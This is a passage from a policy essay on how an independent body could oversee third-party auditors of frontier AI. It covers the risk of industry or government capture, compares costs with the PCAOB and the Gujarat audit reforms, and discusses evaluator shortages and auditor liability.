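Critics can reasonably worry that evaluators or AI companies would come to control the overseer. Brundage and colleagues reply that it should have many board members from outside both industries, strict conflict-of-interest rules, and several sources of funding.

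Governments can also weaken an overseer. A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog raises the unproven suspicion that the PCAOB has gone easy on the most politically influential firms, which shows how quickly people can lose trust in an overseer that depends on one government. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members. This would make a takeover harder, but governments that disagree about AI might struggle to agree on a board.

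Cost is a weaker objection, at least in the one case where researchers have tried to measure it. Duflo and her colleagues estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. No one can yet make a similar estimate for frontier AI, because the main benefit would be a lower risk of disasters that have not happened. A levy on developers could fund an overseer, much as a levy on listed companies funds the PCAOB, and could also pay the auditors so that they no longer depend on their clients.

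The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues want to train academic researchers as auditors and let people without accreditation do limited technical work under supervision. They also propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, because a small auditor might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit. But the protection would remove one of the penalties for poor work, so they want to avoid leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable.

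Until there are more evaluators, an overseer will rarely find it practical to withdraw an accreditation. It could prepare for cases where it must by paying a second evaluator to learn each developer's systems in advance. If the overseer then barred the first evaluator from judging release decisions, the second could take over that work within weeks, and developers would have less reason to object.
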